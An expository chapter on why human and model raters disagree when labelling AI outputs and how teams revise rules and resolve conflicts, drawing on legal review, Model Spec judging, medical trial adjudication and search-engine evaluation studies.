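Raters A and B in the running example disagreed on 20 of 200 answers. The remedy for each disagreement depends on whether it came from a slip, a gap or an ambiguity, and the counts don't show which. A slip is a mistake in applying a clear rule, such as overlooking a false claim. A gap is a case the rule does not cover. If an answer gives a drug's brand name and the rule does not mention brand names, each rater must decide alone whether to pass it. An ambiguity is wording with two reasonable readings. An answer that advises against seeing a doctor satisfies the rule "must mention a doctor" on one reading and breaks it on another.

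Practice and more time can reduce raters' slips, but only a better rule removes gaps and ambiguities. Some gaps never show up as disagreement, because both raters fill them in the same way.

### How many disagreements are slips

In American civil cases, each side must hand over the documents that the other side's request covers. Reviewers of the same collection pick different documents, and some lawyers have concluded that there is no right answer. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, asked whether these differences came from differing opinions or from mistakes.

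In an initial game, eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, looked at 25 drawings of the letter T and picked those that were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. Height and width always differed by more than 5%, so every T had a definite answer, yet the players produced nine different sets of answers. Two players who agreed on 92% of the Ts each judged 88% of all the Ts correctly. Two others agreed on all 25, because neither thought any T was taller than it was wide, but each judged only 64% correctly.

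The main study used documents from the 2009 legal track of TREC, a series of search evaluations. Law students and contract lawyers had sorted 49,285 documents under written guidelines for seven requests. Competing teams could appeal any decision to the senior lawyer who had written the guidelines for that request. They appealed 2,976 decisions, and the senior lawyers overturned 2,652 (89%). Grossman and Cormack reread about 620 of the documents with overturned decisions and labelled each one as clearly covered by the request, clearly not covered, or arguable.

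They judged the senior lawyer clearly right on nearly 90% of the documents, clearly wrong on about 5%, and arguable on only about 5%, although they had expected most of the documents to be arguable. Many of the original mistakes were plain slips. One reviewer had counted an email containing the phrase "rip it to shreds" as a document about shredding evidence. Another had accepted a message about baseball for a request about football, although the guidelines excluded other sports. One of the arguable documents contained a whimsical remark about football on television, and the guidelines excluded jokes about football unless they referred to a particular player, team or game.

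Studying only successful appeals probably makes arguable documents look rarer than they are, since appeals over them may fail more often than appeals against plain mistakes, which should nearly always succeed. Even if all 324 documents with failed appeals were arguable, arguable documents would make up only about 15% of those appealed. Teams may also have left some arguable decisions unchallenged.

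It is also hard to say which documents are arguable. Cormack reread the sample for one request on which Grossman had been the senior lawyer, and thought nine of Grossman's decisions arguable and one clearly wrong. Grossman then relabelled those ten documents without seeing any earlier labels. She repeated five of her original decisions, reversed three and called two documents arguable. Only one of those two was among the nine Cormack had thought arguable. Even two experts working together could not reliably separate ambiguities from mistakes, so the 5% figure is rough.

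### Broad rules and hard cases

Disagreements about a broader rule, OpenAI's Model Spec, had a different cause. The Spec is a long public document on how the company wants its models to behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three model judges whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. The researchers attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the text rather than to judges overlooking something.

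In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge o3 passed the response because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude failed it because omitting well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. The disagreement is about whether "accuracy" forbids only false statements or also misleading omissions, and more careful reading would not settle it.

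The two studies' mixes of causes differ partly because the legal guidelines each covered one narrow request, whereas the Model Spec consists largely of general principles. Zhang and colleagues also designed their queries to bring two values into conflict. A judge can also write a plausible justification for a mistake, making it look like an interpretation. A team therefore has to classify its own disagreements by cause rather than assume that either study's mix applies to its evaluation.

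In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had three paid online annotators judge whether each of 60 responses complied with a single statement from the 11 April 2025 edition of the Model Spec. The annotators' pairwise kappas were 0.226, 0.014 and −0.023. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these low values to the prevalence paradox, since most responses were compliant.

Prevalence can lower kappa considerably, but it does not fully explain these results, because a kappa of zero means that one annotator's labels did not help to predict another's at all. If two annotators pass similar shares of 60 responses but label them independently, kappa has a standard error of about 0.13, so even the value of 0.226 could have arisen by chance. The labels therefore give little evidence that the annotators could recognise violations, although the sample is too small to rule out weak agreement.

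Labels made against the 2025 edition of the Model Spec do not carry over to the October 2026 edition. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and removed much of the detailed style guidance, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. Raters would need the same judgement, so they may find it harder to label compliance with the new text consistently.

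SpecEval also contains a case in which the judges agreed but the rule was at fault, so a team that looked only at disagreements would have missed the problem. One statement in the 2025 edition told the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to avoid advice that could cause injury if improper, and to offer a disclaimer and generic tips instead. A user waiting for an ambulance asked how to perform CPR on a friend who lay unconscious beside a pool. Three models gave instructions, and all the model judges marked all three responses as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose.

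### The same requirement in different words

Researchers can measure the effect of wording directly by rewording a rule without changing what it requires. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) took 12 requirements for the helper in an emotional-support chat, such as asking about the client's situation before giving advice. Each requirement had an affirmative form and a negated form with the same meaning, as well as a conditional form ("if the client has not asked for advice, ...") and an equivalent form with an exception. Writing every form in both Korean and English produced 96 items. Six inexpensive models from three companies applied these items to 60 existing dialogues, translated into Korean, and to 144 short constructed cases.

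The average kappa between models from different companies was 0.687 with Korean rules and 0.745 with English ones. The odds of disagreement were 5.6 times as high for the negated, conditional and exception forms, taken together, as for the affirmative form. The table gives the average kappas for the constructed cases in Korean.

| Form of the rule | Rule in Korean | Rule in English |
|---|---|---|
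| Affirmative | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negated (same meaning as affirmative) | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Conditional | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| With an exception (same meaning as conditional) | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The ratio of 5.6 overstates the effect of wording alone, because a conditional rule requires something different from an affirmative one and may be harder to apply. Only the comparisons within each pair hold the meaning fixed. Negation clearly lowered agreement, especially in Korean, but replacing a condition with an exception made little difference.

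Across both sets of material, the same model also gave different verdicts under the affirmative and negated forms in 14.1% of cases in Korean and 12.1% in English. For the conditional and exception forms, this happened in 14.9% and 11.0% of cases. When one model gives two verdicts under equivalent rules, at least one is wrong, whereas two raters can disagree because they read a rule differently. By the same arithmetic as for two raters, the error rate averaged over the two forms is at least half the rate of differing verdicts, or about 7% for the affirmative and negated forms in Korean.

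In one case, the rule required that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing", and the counsellor ended the chat with a summary. Claude Haiku 4.5 noted that the counsellor had summarised but still marked the rule as violated. This was a slip, since the rule has only one sensible reading, but the double negative made it more likely. Simpler wording can therefore reduce slips as well as ambiguity, so it can help even when a rule is already clear.

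Han and Kim also tested a real ambiguity. In 36 cases the client hinted at the circumstances for an exception without stating them, so the literal and intended readings of the rule led to opposite verdicts. Depending on the model, between 43% and 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading.

Claude drafted all the items and nobody reviewed them before the experiment, so some pairs may not be quite equivalent. The models also did not always give the same verdict on identical requests, so some flips would have occurred without any change of wording. Stronger judges may flip less often. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned before answering, flipped between the affirmative and negated forms in 3.5% of the constructed Korean cases when the rules were in Korean and in none when they were in English. The study had no human raters, but a team could run the same test on people by giving them equivalent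 versions of a rule in separate sessions.

Differences in wording can also be mistaken for differences between people and models. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had native speakers of 11 languages check 179 answers to mathematics problems that a model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, had already assessed. Kappa between the people and the judge was 0.932 on whether the answer was correct. For the 142 answers they had marked wrong, the people then judged whether the answering model had noticed a key detail and later dropped or misused it. They agreed with the judge on 72 of these answers, and kappa was 0.093.

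People agreed fairly well on the kind of error. When a second native speaker of each language relabelled the same answers, kappa between the first and second speakers was 0.659 on the 121 answers to which both gave a definite label. Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions that the people had received. On 106 answers with definite labels, its kappa with the second group of speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the kappa between the two groups of people.

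The original prompt differed in four ways. It told the judge to count details that the model had "invented" as well as those it had noticed, to look for evidence of several kinds of error, and to compare the answer with the reference, and it gave no worked example. The experiment cannot show which difference mattered most. The people may also have agreed partly because they all saw the same example and took the same narrow reading from it. But most of the apparent disagreement between people and model came from the instructions.

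Some of the disagreement came from faulty translations, not from the rule or the raters. In two problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out a clause about which puppies had spots, so nobody could reach the reference answer from the text. On the 32 answers to these problems, the original judge found the error 27 times, while the two groups of people found it 4 and 8 times. A team sorting its disagreements should therefore also check the question and the reference answer.

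### A gap that one sentence could close

Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, asked five models to diagnose conditions of the teeth and jaws. Two raters independently compared 600 of the diagnoses with an answer key. They agreed on 574 (95.7%), with a kappa of 0.90. Of the 26 disagreements, 20 came from synonyms or closely related terms, and the other 6 were real differences in classification.

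The rule already covered other awkward cases. If an answer listed several unranked diagnoses, the raters judged the first, and they marked an answer with no diagnosis as incorrect. The experts who wrote the answer key had also treated synonyms as equivalent, but this evidently did not settle which terms in the models' answers were synonyms of the reference diagnosis and which named something slightly different.

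Adding a sentence such as "accept only the names listed for this case", with a list for each case, could close most of this gap. If it resolved all 20 disagreements about terms, observed agreement would be 99% and kappa about 0.98, although the raters would be no more careful than before. The team would still have to choose the names well, because an incomplete list would make both raters mark correct answers as failures.

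*CompOrca* (2026) labels whether responses in a training dataset comply with the request. Its rule includes a sentence of this kind for non-answers, which says that choosing "not enough information" complies if the request offers it as an option. Two annotators agreed on 96.7% of 150 examples, with a kappa of 0.933. *CompOrca* did not test the rule without this sentence, so the sentence's effect on agreement is unknown.

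### Outputs with more than one correct label

Adding sentences to a rule works only if its author knows which label is right. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that some outputs have several correct labels. They call this rating indeterminacy and trace it to missing context and incomplete definitions of terms such as "toxic". For example, a comment may be toxic in one setting and harmless in another, so a careful rater who doesn't know the setting can see that either label could be correct.

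Most studies nevertheless force raters to choose one label, which can create disagreement between people who hold the same view. Suppose A and B both think 40 of the 200 answers could reasonably pass or fail, and they agree on the other 160. If each tosses a coin for the 40, they will disagree on about 20, as many as in the running example. A statistician would see 90% agreement and might send the raters for more training, which would not help.

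Guerdan and colleagues propose that raters select every label they consider reasonable, and they call the selected labels a response set. For example, if 50% of raters select only "yes", 20% only "no" and 30% both, then 80% accept "yes" and 50% accept "no". A model judge is good if its acceptance rates are close to these. If the raters who selected both had to choose one label and split evenly, 65% of all raters would choose "yes" and 35% "no".

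Nobody can recover the response sets from those forced choices alone. An even split could mean that half the raters firmly believe "yes" and half firmly believe "no", or that all of them accept both labels and chose at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that recovering the response sets is possible only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels seem right. One way to do this is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

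They tested the method on 11 rating tasks with eight commercial models as judges. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced choices could lead to one that performed as much as 30% worse than the judge chosen with response sets. For toxic comments, forced choice ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh, while response sets ranked Mistral Small first. These comparisons show that the choice of method matters a great deal, but they use people's response sets as the standard. Someone who thinks that raters tick both labels to avoid a hard decision will not accept that standard.

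An evaluation needs one verdict, because a benchmark has to count each answer as correct or not, and a content filter has to block a comment or let it through. Guerdan and colleagues would leave that decision to whoever uses the labels. A cautious moderator could block every comment that is toxic on any reasonable reading. The investigators in a benchmark study could state in advance that a rating of "either" counts as a failure, or report the score both ways.

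A single verdict is defensible when readers can see how the investigators reached it. Beesetty's classification of errors shows how an unnoticed tie-break can change the results. The original judge found evidence of more than one kind of error in 50.1% of wrong answers, and a program kept whichever kind it tested for first. With the same evidence from the judge, noticing and then dropping a detail accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of the failures, depending on the order of the tests.

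An "either" option also has a drawback, because raters use it unevenly. Beesetty's first group of native speakers never chose "not sure" in 179 judgements, while the second group answered "unclear" for 21 of 142. For questions with a reference answer, a written tie-break will usually be enough if investigators also report how many outputs needed it. Response sets are more useful for qualities such as toxicity or helpfulness, where even a long rule doesn't settle how to judge many outputs.

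### Revising a rule

Teams usually find gaps and ambiguities in a pilot round, in which the raters label some practice outputs and then examine their disagreements. Suppose a team is scoring diagnoses and starts with this rule:

*Version 1. Mark the answer correct if it gives the reference diagnosis.*

In a pilot with 100 answers, the raters disagree on 12. Four disagreements are slips. The other eight concern answers that give the right diagnosis under another name, which the rule does not mention. The team adds a sentence:

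*Version 2. Mark the answer correct if it gives the reference diagnosis. Synonyms count.*

The raters label 100 new answers and disagree on nine. Four are slips again, but five concern a problem that the new sentence created. Where the reference is "rheumatoid arthritis" and the answer is "inflammatory arthritis", one rater treats the broader term as a synonym and the other does not. The team replaces the sentence:

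*Version 3. Mark the answer correct if it gives the reference diagnosis under any name on the list for that question. Mark every other answer incorrect.*

On another 100 new answers, the raters disagree on five. One disagreement concerns a correct name missing from the list, which the team can add. The other four are slips, so rewriting the rule further is unlikely to achieve much.

If the team had tested version 2 on the original 100 answers, it would probably have found only the four slips and stopped revising. The new sentence settled the eight disputes that had prompted it, and those answers happened not to include any broader terms. A rule fits the cases used to write it better than it fits new ones. A pilot on new answers can still miss a problem. If the problem affects 2% of outputs, a pilot of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no example.

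Retesting only the disputed answers is worse still, because disagreement would fall even if the rule stayed the same. Suppose all 12 original disagreements were random slips, and each answer had a 12% chance of causing one. If the raters relabelled just those 12 answers under the old rule, they would disagree on one or two. The raters may also remember what the team decided about each answer.

Fresh answers remove these biases but not chance variation. If disagreements fall from 12 in 100 answers to 5 in another 100, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 1. In a pilot of this size, the reasons for the disagreements are often more informative than their number.

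A revision can raise agreement without improving the rule. If the team had told raters to pass any answer containing the words "rheumatoid arthritis", the raters would almost never have disagreed, but they would have passed "this is not rheumatoid arthritis". After each revision, someone who knows what the evaluation is meant to measure should read the answers whose labels changed and a sample of those on which the raters agreed.

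## Studies of how disagreements are resolved, and whether the results change

Even with a good rule, raters make some mistakes and so disagree on some outputs, but most evaluations need one label for each output. How investigators choose that label can change a score substantially. In the running example, raters A and B disagreed on 20 of the stronger model's 200 answers and on 20 of the weaker model's. The table gives each model's share of correct answers under four simple ways of handling those disagreements.

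| Treatment of a conflict | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if either rater passes | 95% | 55% | 40 |
| Count as half correct | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| Pass only if both raters pass | 85% | 45% | 40 |
| Leave out | 94.4% | 50% | 44.4 |

The first three treatments change both scores but not the gap between them. Leaving conflicts out widens the gap, because it removes 20 disputed answers from a model whose other answers nearly all passed. Most studies instead ask a person to settle conflicts, and the result depends on what that person sees.

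### Who settles a conflict, and what they see

In discussion to consensus, the two raters review the output and the rule together, explain their labels and talk until they agree. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, uses this scheme for two of its stages, and a senior researcher decides if the raters cannot agree. Discussion works well for correcting slips, since a rater who overlooked a false claim only needs someone to point it out. But each rater knows the other's label and usually knows who is senior, so the final label may reflect deference. Kahan and colleagues warn that a group dominated by one person in effect becomes a single rater, and possibly a poor one.

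When two raters disagree, a third can read the output and both labels and choose between them. This can cause anchoring, a pull towards judgements one has already seen. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* (van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) describes such a scheme in MR CLEAN, a Dutch stroke trial with 500 patients. A nurse interviewed each patient by telephone and scored their disability on a seven-point scale. Two neurologists who did not know the treatment then scored a written report of the interview, each working alone. They disagreed on 75 patients, and a third neurologist decided those cases after seeing both of their scores and the nurse's. The third neurologist gave the same score as the nurse in 45 of the 75 cases. The nurse may well have been right, but the agreement would be better evidence of that if the third neurologist had not seen the nurse's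 scores.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that the European standard is two readers, with a third who decides if they disagree, but that British systems let the second reader see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found signs that second readers who could see a decision to recall a woman for more tests sometimes copied it. When they did, there was no disagreement, so the third reader never saw the case.

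Alternatively, the third rater can label the output from scratch, seeing only what the first two saw. With two possible labels, this gives the same result as a majority of three independent raters but takes fewer labels (420 instead of 600 for the stronger model in the running example). If the team sends only disputed outputs, the third rater will know that each one is disputed and may look harder for faults. Mixing in some outputs on which the first two agreed hides which ones are disputed, and also tests the agreed labels.

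A majority vote among three raters needs no discussion, but the raters can choose three different labels if the rule allows more than two. This happened for 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%) in another stage of *SafeTutors*, and the senior researcher decided them. *SITAR* (2026), a study of errors in speech recognition, used a language model's earlier label as the third vote. Its two annotators disagreed on 12 of 120 items, and the model's label matched one annotator's on five and the other's on seven. This method takes little extra work and keeps one annotator from deferring to the other, but it would be circular if researchers then used the final labels to check the model's own.

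When two raters give different numerical scores, investigators can average them. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) had two physicians score 360 responses to clinical cases from 0 to 24. Six models had each answered 30 cases in English and in Polish. The physicians' scores differed for 125 responses, typically by one or two points. The investigators used the average for 107 of these. A third physician scored the 18 with the largest gaps, which ranged from 3 to 8 points, and that score replaced the average of the first two.

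Averaging scores that differed slightly probably did little harm, since one model, Qwen 2.5, scored 6.73 points higher in English than in Polish. Oddly, though, the final scores for the 18 most disputed responses were each based on one person's score, while all the others were based on two people's. Taking the median of the three scores would have limited any one physician's influence.

Finally, investigators can leave conflicts unresolved. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled disagreements using the same patient records as the annotators, and the team dropped any question that the haematologist could not answer either. Dropping such questions acknowledges that they lack a trusted answer, but it makes the test easier. *STABLEVAL* (2026) instead keeps every label, estimates each annotator's reliability and carries the remaining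 uncertainty into the systems' scores. It judges a scoring method by whether the ranking of systems stays the same when some annotators are left out. Errors that annotators share can still distort its results, as they can with the method of Dawid and Skene.

### How much a third rater helps

Kahan and colleagues begin their comparison of these schemes with a short calculation. If three raters each misjudge 10% of outputs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

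3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate therefore falls from 10% to 2.8%. It falls much less if the raters tend to make the same mistakes. The table extends the calculation to correlated errors, using the same beta-binomial model as the team's simulations.

| Correlation between raters' errors | Outputs on which the majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 0.10 | 4.7% |
| 0.25 | 6.8% |
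| 0.50 | 8.8% |
| 0.90 | 10.0% |

The simulations measured the effect on a trial's power, the chance that it detects a real difference. With perfect labels, the simulated trial of 1,000 patients had a power of 80%. With error rates of 20%, going from one rater to three raised the power from 40.1% to 55.9% if the correlation was 0.10, but only from 39.6% to 39.7% if it was 0.90. More than three raters added little. Even at the low correlation, going from five to seven raised the power by 3.7 percentage points.

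Kahan and colleagues also say that the correlation between raters' errors in the simulations is equivalent to kappa, and that published values are often above 0.50, so more than three raters will rarely be worthwhile. The two are not equivalent, because kappa also rises when raters agree on the right answer. For example, two raters with independent error rates of 10% have a kappa of 0.64 if half the outputs are correct, yet a third rater would help them as much as a third rater ever can. A high kappa is therefore no reason to leave out a third rater. The advice to stop at three is still sensible, because each extra rater adds less than the one before.

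The same model can show when a panel is worth convening. Suppose three raters working alone each misjudge 20% of outputs, with a correlation of 0.50. Their majority is then wrong on 18.4%. If discussion lowers each rater's error rate to 19% but raises the correlation to 0.90, the majority is wrong on 19.0%, slightly more than before. If discussion lowers the error rate to 18% instead, the majority is wrong on 18.0%, a small improvement. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, and recommend a panel only if it is likely to reduce errors by enough to justify the extra cost.

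### Rechecking only the failures

Some trials save money by sending the central experts only the events that a local doctor has reported. The equivalent for language models is to recheck only the outputs that one rater or an automatic grader has failed. An output then counts as a failure only if the reviewer also fails it, and nobody reviews wrong outputs that passed the first check.

Suppose a grader misjudges 10% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, a human reviewer misjudges 5% of each, and their errors are independent.

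| Procedure | Wrong outputs passed | Correct outputs failed | Score of a system that is 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| Reviewer rechecks the grader's failures | 14.5% | 0.5% | 91% |
| Reviewer labels everything | 5% | 5% | 86% |

Kahan and colleagues conclude that having experts review only suspected events usually gives a more biased comparison than having them review everything. In this example, the two error rates total 15% when the reviewer rechecks only failures and 10% when the reviewer labels everything, so rechecking only failures understates the true gap between two systems more.

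Rechecking also has an advantage that their criterion does not measure. When most outputs are correct, wrongly failed outputs are the main source of error in the score, and rechecking removes nearly all of them. In the table, it gives a score of 91%, the closest of the three to the true 90%. But it passes almost three times as many wrong outputs as full review does, so it is a bad choice for an evaluation meant to find them.

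Kahan and colleagues also point out that the scheme is contradictory because it treats the first assessor as too unreliable to say that an event happened but reliable enough to say that none did. If the committee in Lopes and Wilson's heart-drug trial had reviewed only the local doctors' diagnoses, it would have missed all 270 heart attacks that it added. Under a better version of the scheme, every case except clear non-events goes to review. For language models, the grader would send the reviewer every output that is not an obvious pass.

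A team should choose which outputs to recheck in the same way for every system. If two systems were both 90% correct and the reviewer in the table rechecked the failures of only one, that system would score 91% and the other 82%.

### Errors that nobody disputed

Sending a third rater only the disagreements has a similar weakness. In medical testing, this is called discrepant resolution. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) explain that it does not automatically remove the bias from an imperfect reference test, and recommend retesting at least some of the cases on which the first two tests agreed. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the practice and its problems.

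Reviewing only the disagreements can inflate an automatic grader's measured accuracy when a team checks it against human labels. Suppose the grader and a human rater agree on 180 of 200 outputs, and a third person settles the other 20 by tossing a coin. About ten of the tosses will favour the grader, so its measured accuracy rises from 90% to about 95%. It could not have fallen, because nobody reviewed the 180 labels that already matched.

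Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared a majority vote with discussion on 1,958 photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists graded each photograph for damage caused by diabetes, on a five-point scale, and then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached consensus. The specialists working alone had detected between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the consensus graded moderate or worse, and their majority vote had detected 88.1%.

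The choice of labels also affected how much a change to a computer model appeared to help. The team had increased the resolution of the images that the model used to detect mild or worse disease. This raised the area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy, from 0.952 to 0.984 when the team scored the model against the consensus, but by barely one percentage point when they scored it against the majority vote. A team with only majority labels might have dismissed a useful improvement.

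These results favour discussion, but the same three specialists produced the consensus, so it is not an independent check on them. The 11.9% also excludes any case that all three had missed, because they did not discuss photographs on which they agreed. Discussion also changed the rule. The specialists settled on more precise boundaries between grades and discovered that some of them had been using a different definition of swelling near the centre of the retina. They reassessed every photograph that might show such swelling, including those not in dispute. Any team that clarifies its rule during adjudication should also recheck the agreed cases that the change might affect, because they were labelled under the old rule.

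In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) looked for errors that no annotator had disputed. They divided chatbots' answers to medical questions into short sections, and a mixed group of medical professionals, students and AI researchers marked the sections that contained factual errors. Of 1,741 sections containing claims, 77% received the same label from everyone who read them, but that label was "error" in only six cases.

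The language model GPT-5 then searched the sections for errors too. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers separately adjudicated 834 sections: 402 on which the annotators had disagreed, 389 in which only GPT-5 had found an error, and 43 others, mostly ones where the researchers had prompted the chatbot to make an error and nobody had noticed one. By both groups' labels, an individual annotator had found about 20% of the errors. GPT-5 had found 71% by the experts' labels and 80% by the fact-checkers'.

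Only 2% of the errors GPT-5 reported counted as real when checked against the annotators' unanimous labels, but 90% did when checked against the adjudicated labels.

The 20% figure probably makes the annotators look worse than they were. Their instructions did not cover missing information or ask them to verify references, but some adjudicators counted both as errors. The adjudicators also read comments from the annotators and GPT-5, and some medical experts who had first seen no error changed their minds afterwards. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a persuasive but mistaken comment could have this effect. However, the experts reported a major error in 35% of their first judgements, made before they had read any comments, so trivial faults and persuasive comments cannot explain the whole result.

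GPT-5's scores are inflated because its output helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw. When the researchers ran it again without adjudicating the new findings, it scored lower but still found far more errors than an individual annotator did.

Adjudicators did not always agree either. Two medical experts who saw the same section gave it the same label 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers did so 67% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha for the experts was 0.05, partly because they labelled most of these sections as errors. The adjudicators' labels are better than the first ones mainly because the adjudicators had more time and evidence, but a third opinion could still overturn many of them.

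Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers that specialists had already labelled. Medical experts confirmed 78% of the errors that GPT-5 reported in sections the original labels had treated as correct. Some of these errors, such as a mistake about the use of stirrups in a prenatal test, may have been too minor for MedExpert's original rule. The original labels were therefore incomplete under a broad definition of error, but the specialists may still have applied their own rule correctly.

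### Many changed labels, few changed results

Adjudication in medical trials has hardly ever changed the conclusions, even though it has usually changed many labels. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, report a comparison of 14 trials in which both local doctors and central experts had decided whether patients had a stroke or a related event. The team calculated each trial's treatment effect separately from each set of labels and divided one result by the other. The pooled ratio was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.10), so on average the experts' labels gave almost the same effect as the local doctors' labels. A review of 47 trials from many fields of medicine found a ratio of 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04).

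In MR CLEAN, the neurologists changed the nurse's score for 53 of the 500 patients (10.6%), but the odds ratio for the treatment's benefit only rose from 1.60 to 1.67. They changed 10.3% of scores in the treated group and 10.9% in the control group, in similar directions, so the changes largely cancelled out in the comparison.

Sluis, de Jonge and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*, examined a stroke trial in which three blinded experts in each country watched a video of every patient's interview. The median of their scores differed from the local doctor's score for about 26% of 1,117 patients, but the estimated effects of the three treatments hardly changed. None of the treatments worked, so the trial cannot show whether scoring errors would shrink a real effect. It does show that unblinded local doctors had not created a false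 effect by favouring one group.

This stability depends on whether the errors favour one treatment. In simulations that Godolphin and colleagues also describe, mislabelling about 2% to 6% of the patients was enough to change a trial's result if the errors favoured one treatment. If the errors were random, about 65% of the events had to be wrong in a typical trial of 5,000 patients. In nine of the 15 trials in their earlier review, the local doctors did not know which treatment patients received, so adjudication had little bias to remove. The 21 trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected are a better guide to what happens without blinding, because knowing the treatment did bias the labels in those trials.

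*Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared local doctors' assessments with those of central reviewers in cancer trials without blinding. The local doctors' assessments made drugs look about 5% better at delaying tumour growth or death (ratio 0.95, interval 0.91 to 0.98), but no better at shrinking tumours (1.00, 0.91 to 1.09). Of the 149 reports that had used both kinds of assessor for tumour growth or death, only 92 gave both results. If investigators tended to leave out one result when the two disagreed, the true bias is larger.

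Adjudication can also be expensive. In nine stroke trials, it cost an average of about £2,300 per corrected label. For a comparison with good blinding and a clear rule, the money may be better spent on more outputs. Adjudication is easier to justify when the question is vague. In one trial, local doctors and central experts agreed only 54% of the time on how likely the treatment was to have caused a patient's complication.

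### Rankings of search engines

Research on search engines has the longest record of testing whether different labels change a ranking. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) used 48 search topics from TREC for which three assessors had independently judged the same documents. The labels for each topic could come from any of the three assessors, so there were 3⁴⁸ possible sets of labels. Voorhees drew many of these sets at random, ranked the search engines using each set and compared the rankings.

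The comparison used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. *Stability of Laboratory Tests*, from NIST, the American standards institute that runs TREC, reports an average tau of 0.938. About 3% of pairs therefore switched order, even though the sets of documents that two assessors called relevant overlapped by only about 40%. The rankings were about as stable when a group's opinion replaced a single assessor's, so the choice between one rater and several mattered little for ranking systems.

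Voorhees states in the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that a system's absolute score changes with the assessor and is not meaningful by itself.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment on 43 topics from 2019, with eight new annotators and four grades of relevance. Agreement with the original labels was poor, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.19. Tau was still about 0.90, so roughly 5% of system pairs changed places, but the changes were concentrated among modern systems. Systems that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly in the ranking under the new labels, and systems based on language models often changed places with other neural systems even when their scores were originally far apart.

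The researchers also scored the new annotators' judgements against the original labels, as if the judgements were a search engine's ranking. The annotators reached at most 0.81 on the main measure, and the best systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. A further improvement on this test might only mean that a system had learned the original assessors' preferences. A stable ranking across good and bad systems is therefore weak evidence about the order of the best ones.

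Other recent results are mixed. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), which tested cross-language search, replacing the official labels with a second assessor's gave a tau of 0.829 for Chinese and 0.650 for another language on the same measure. At 0.650, about one pair of systems in six changes order, though some of this is chance, because assessors relabelled only 28 topics across all the languages. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian collection, ranked 15 systems with different annotators' labels and concluded that the rankings were not equivalent by Voorhees's standard. Some annotators' labels changed the order of the top four systems.

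*Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the rule for resolving disagreements between experts can change how models are ranked. Annotators chose the better of two responses, A or B, or called a tie. The two experts who judged each item disagreed on 50.1% of items, so a convention decided about half of the labels. Under the original convention, the experts and another pool of annotators ranked the models identically, though they differed on many items. Under a hypothetical convention that favoured A over a tie and a tie over B, tau between the two rankings fell to 0.467. The reverse convention had no such effect. The fall resulted from an imbalance in the data, where B won 1.78 times as often as A, and not from a difference in what the annotators valued.

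### When the choice of scheme matters

The method of resolving disagreements is most likely to change a ranking when the systems' scores are close. Suppose both raters pass 170 of system X's 200 answers, disagree on 20 and both fail 10. For system Y, the counts are 172, 16 and 12. If an answer passes only when both raters pass it, Y leads by 86% to 85%. If it passes when either rater passes it, X leads by 95% to 94%. If each disagreement counts as half a pass, both systems score 90%.

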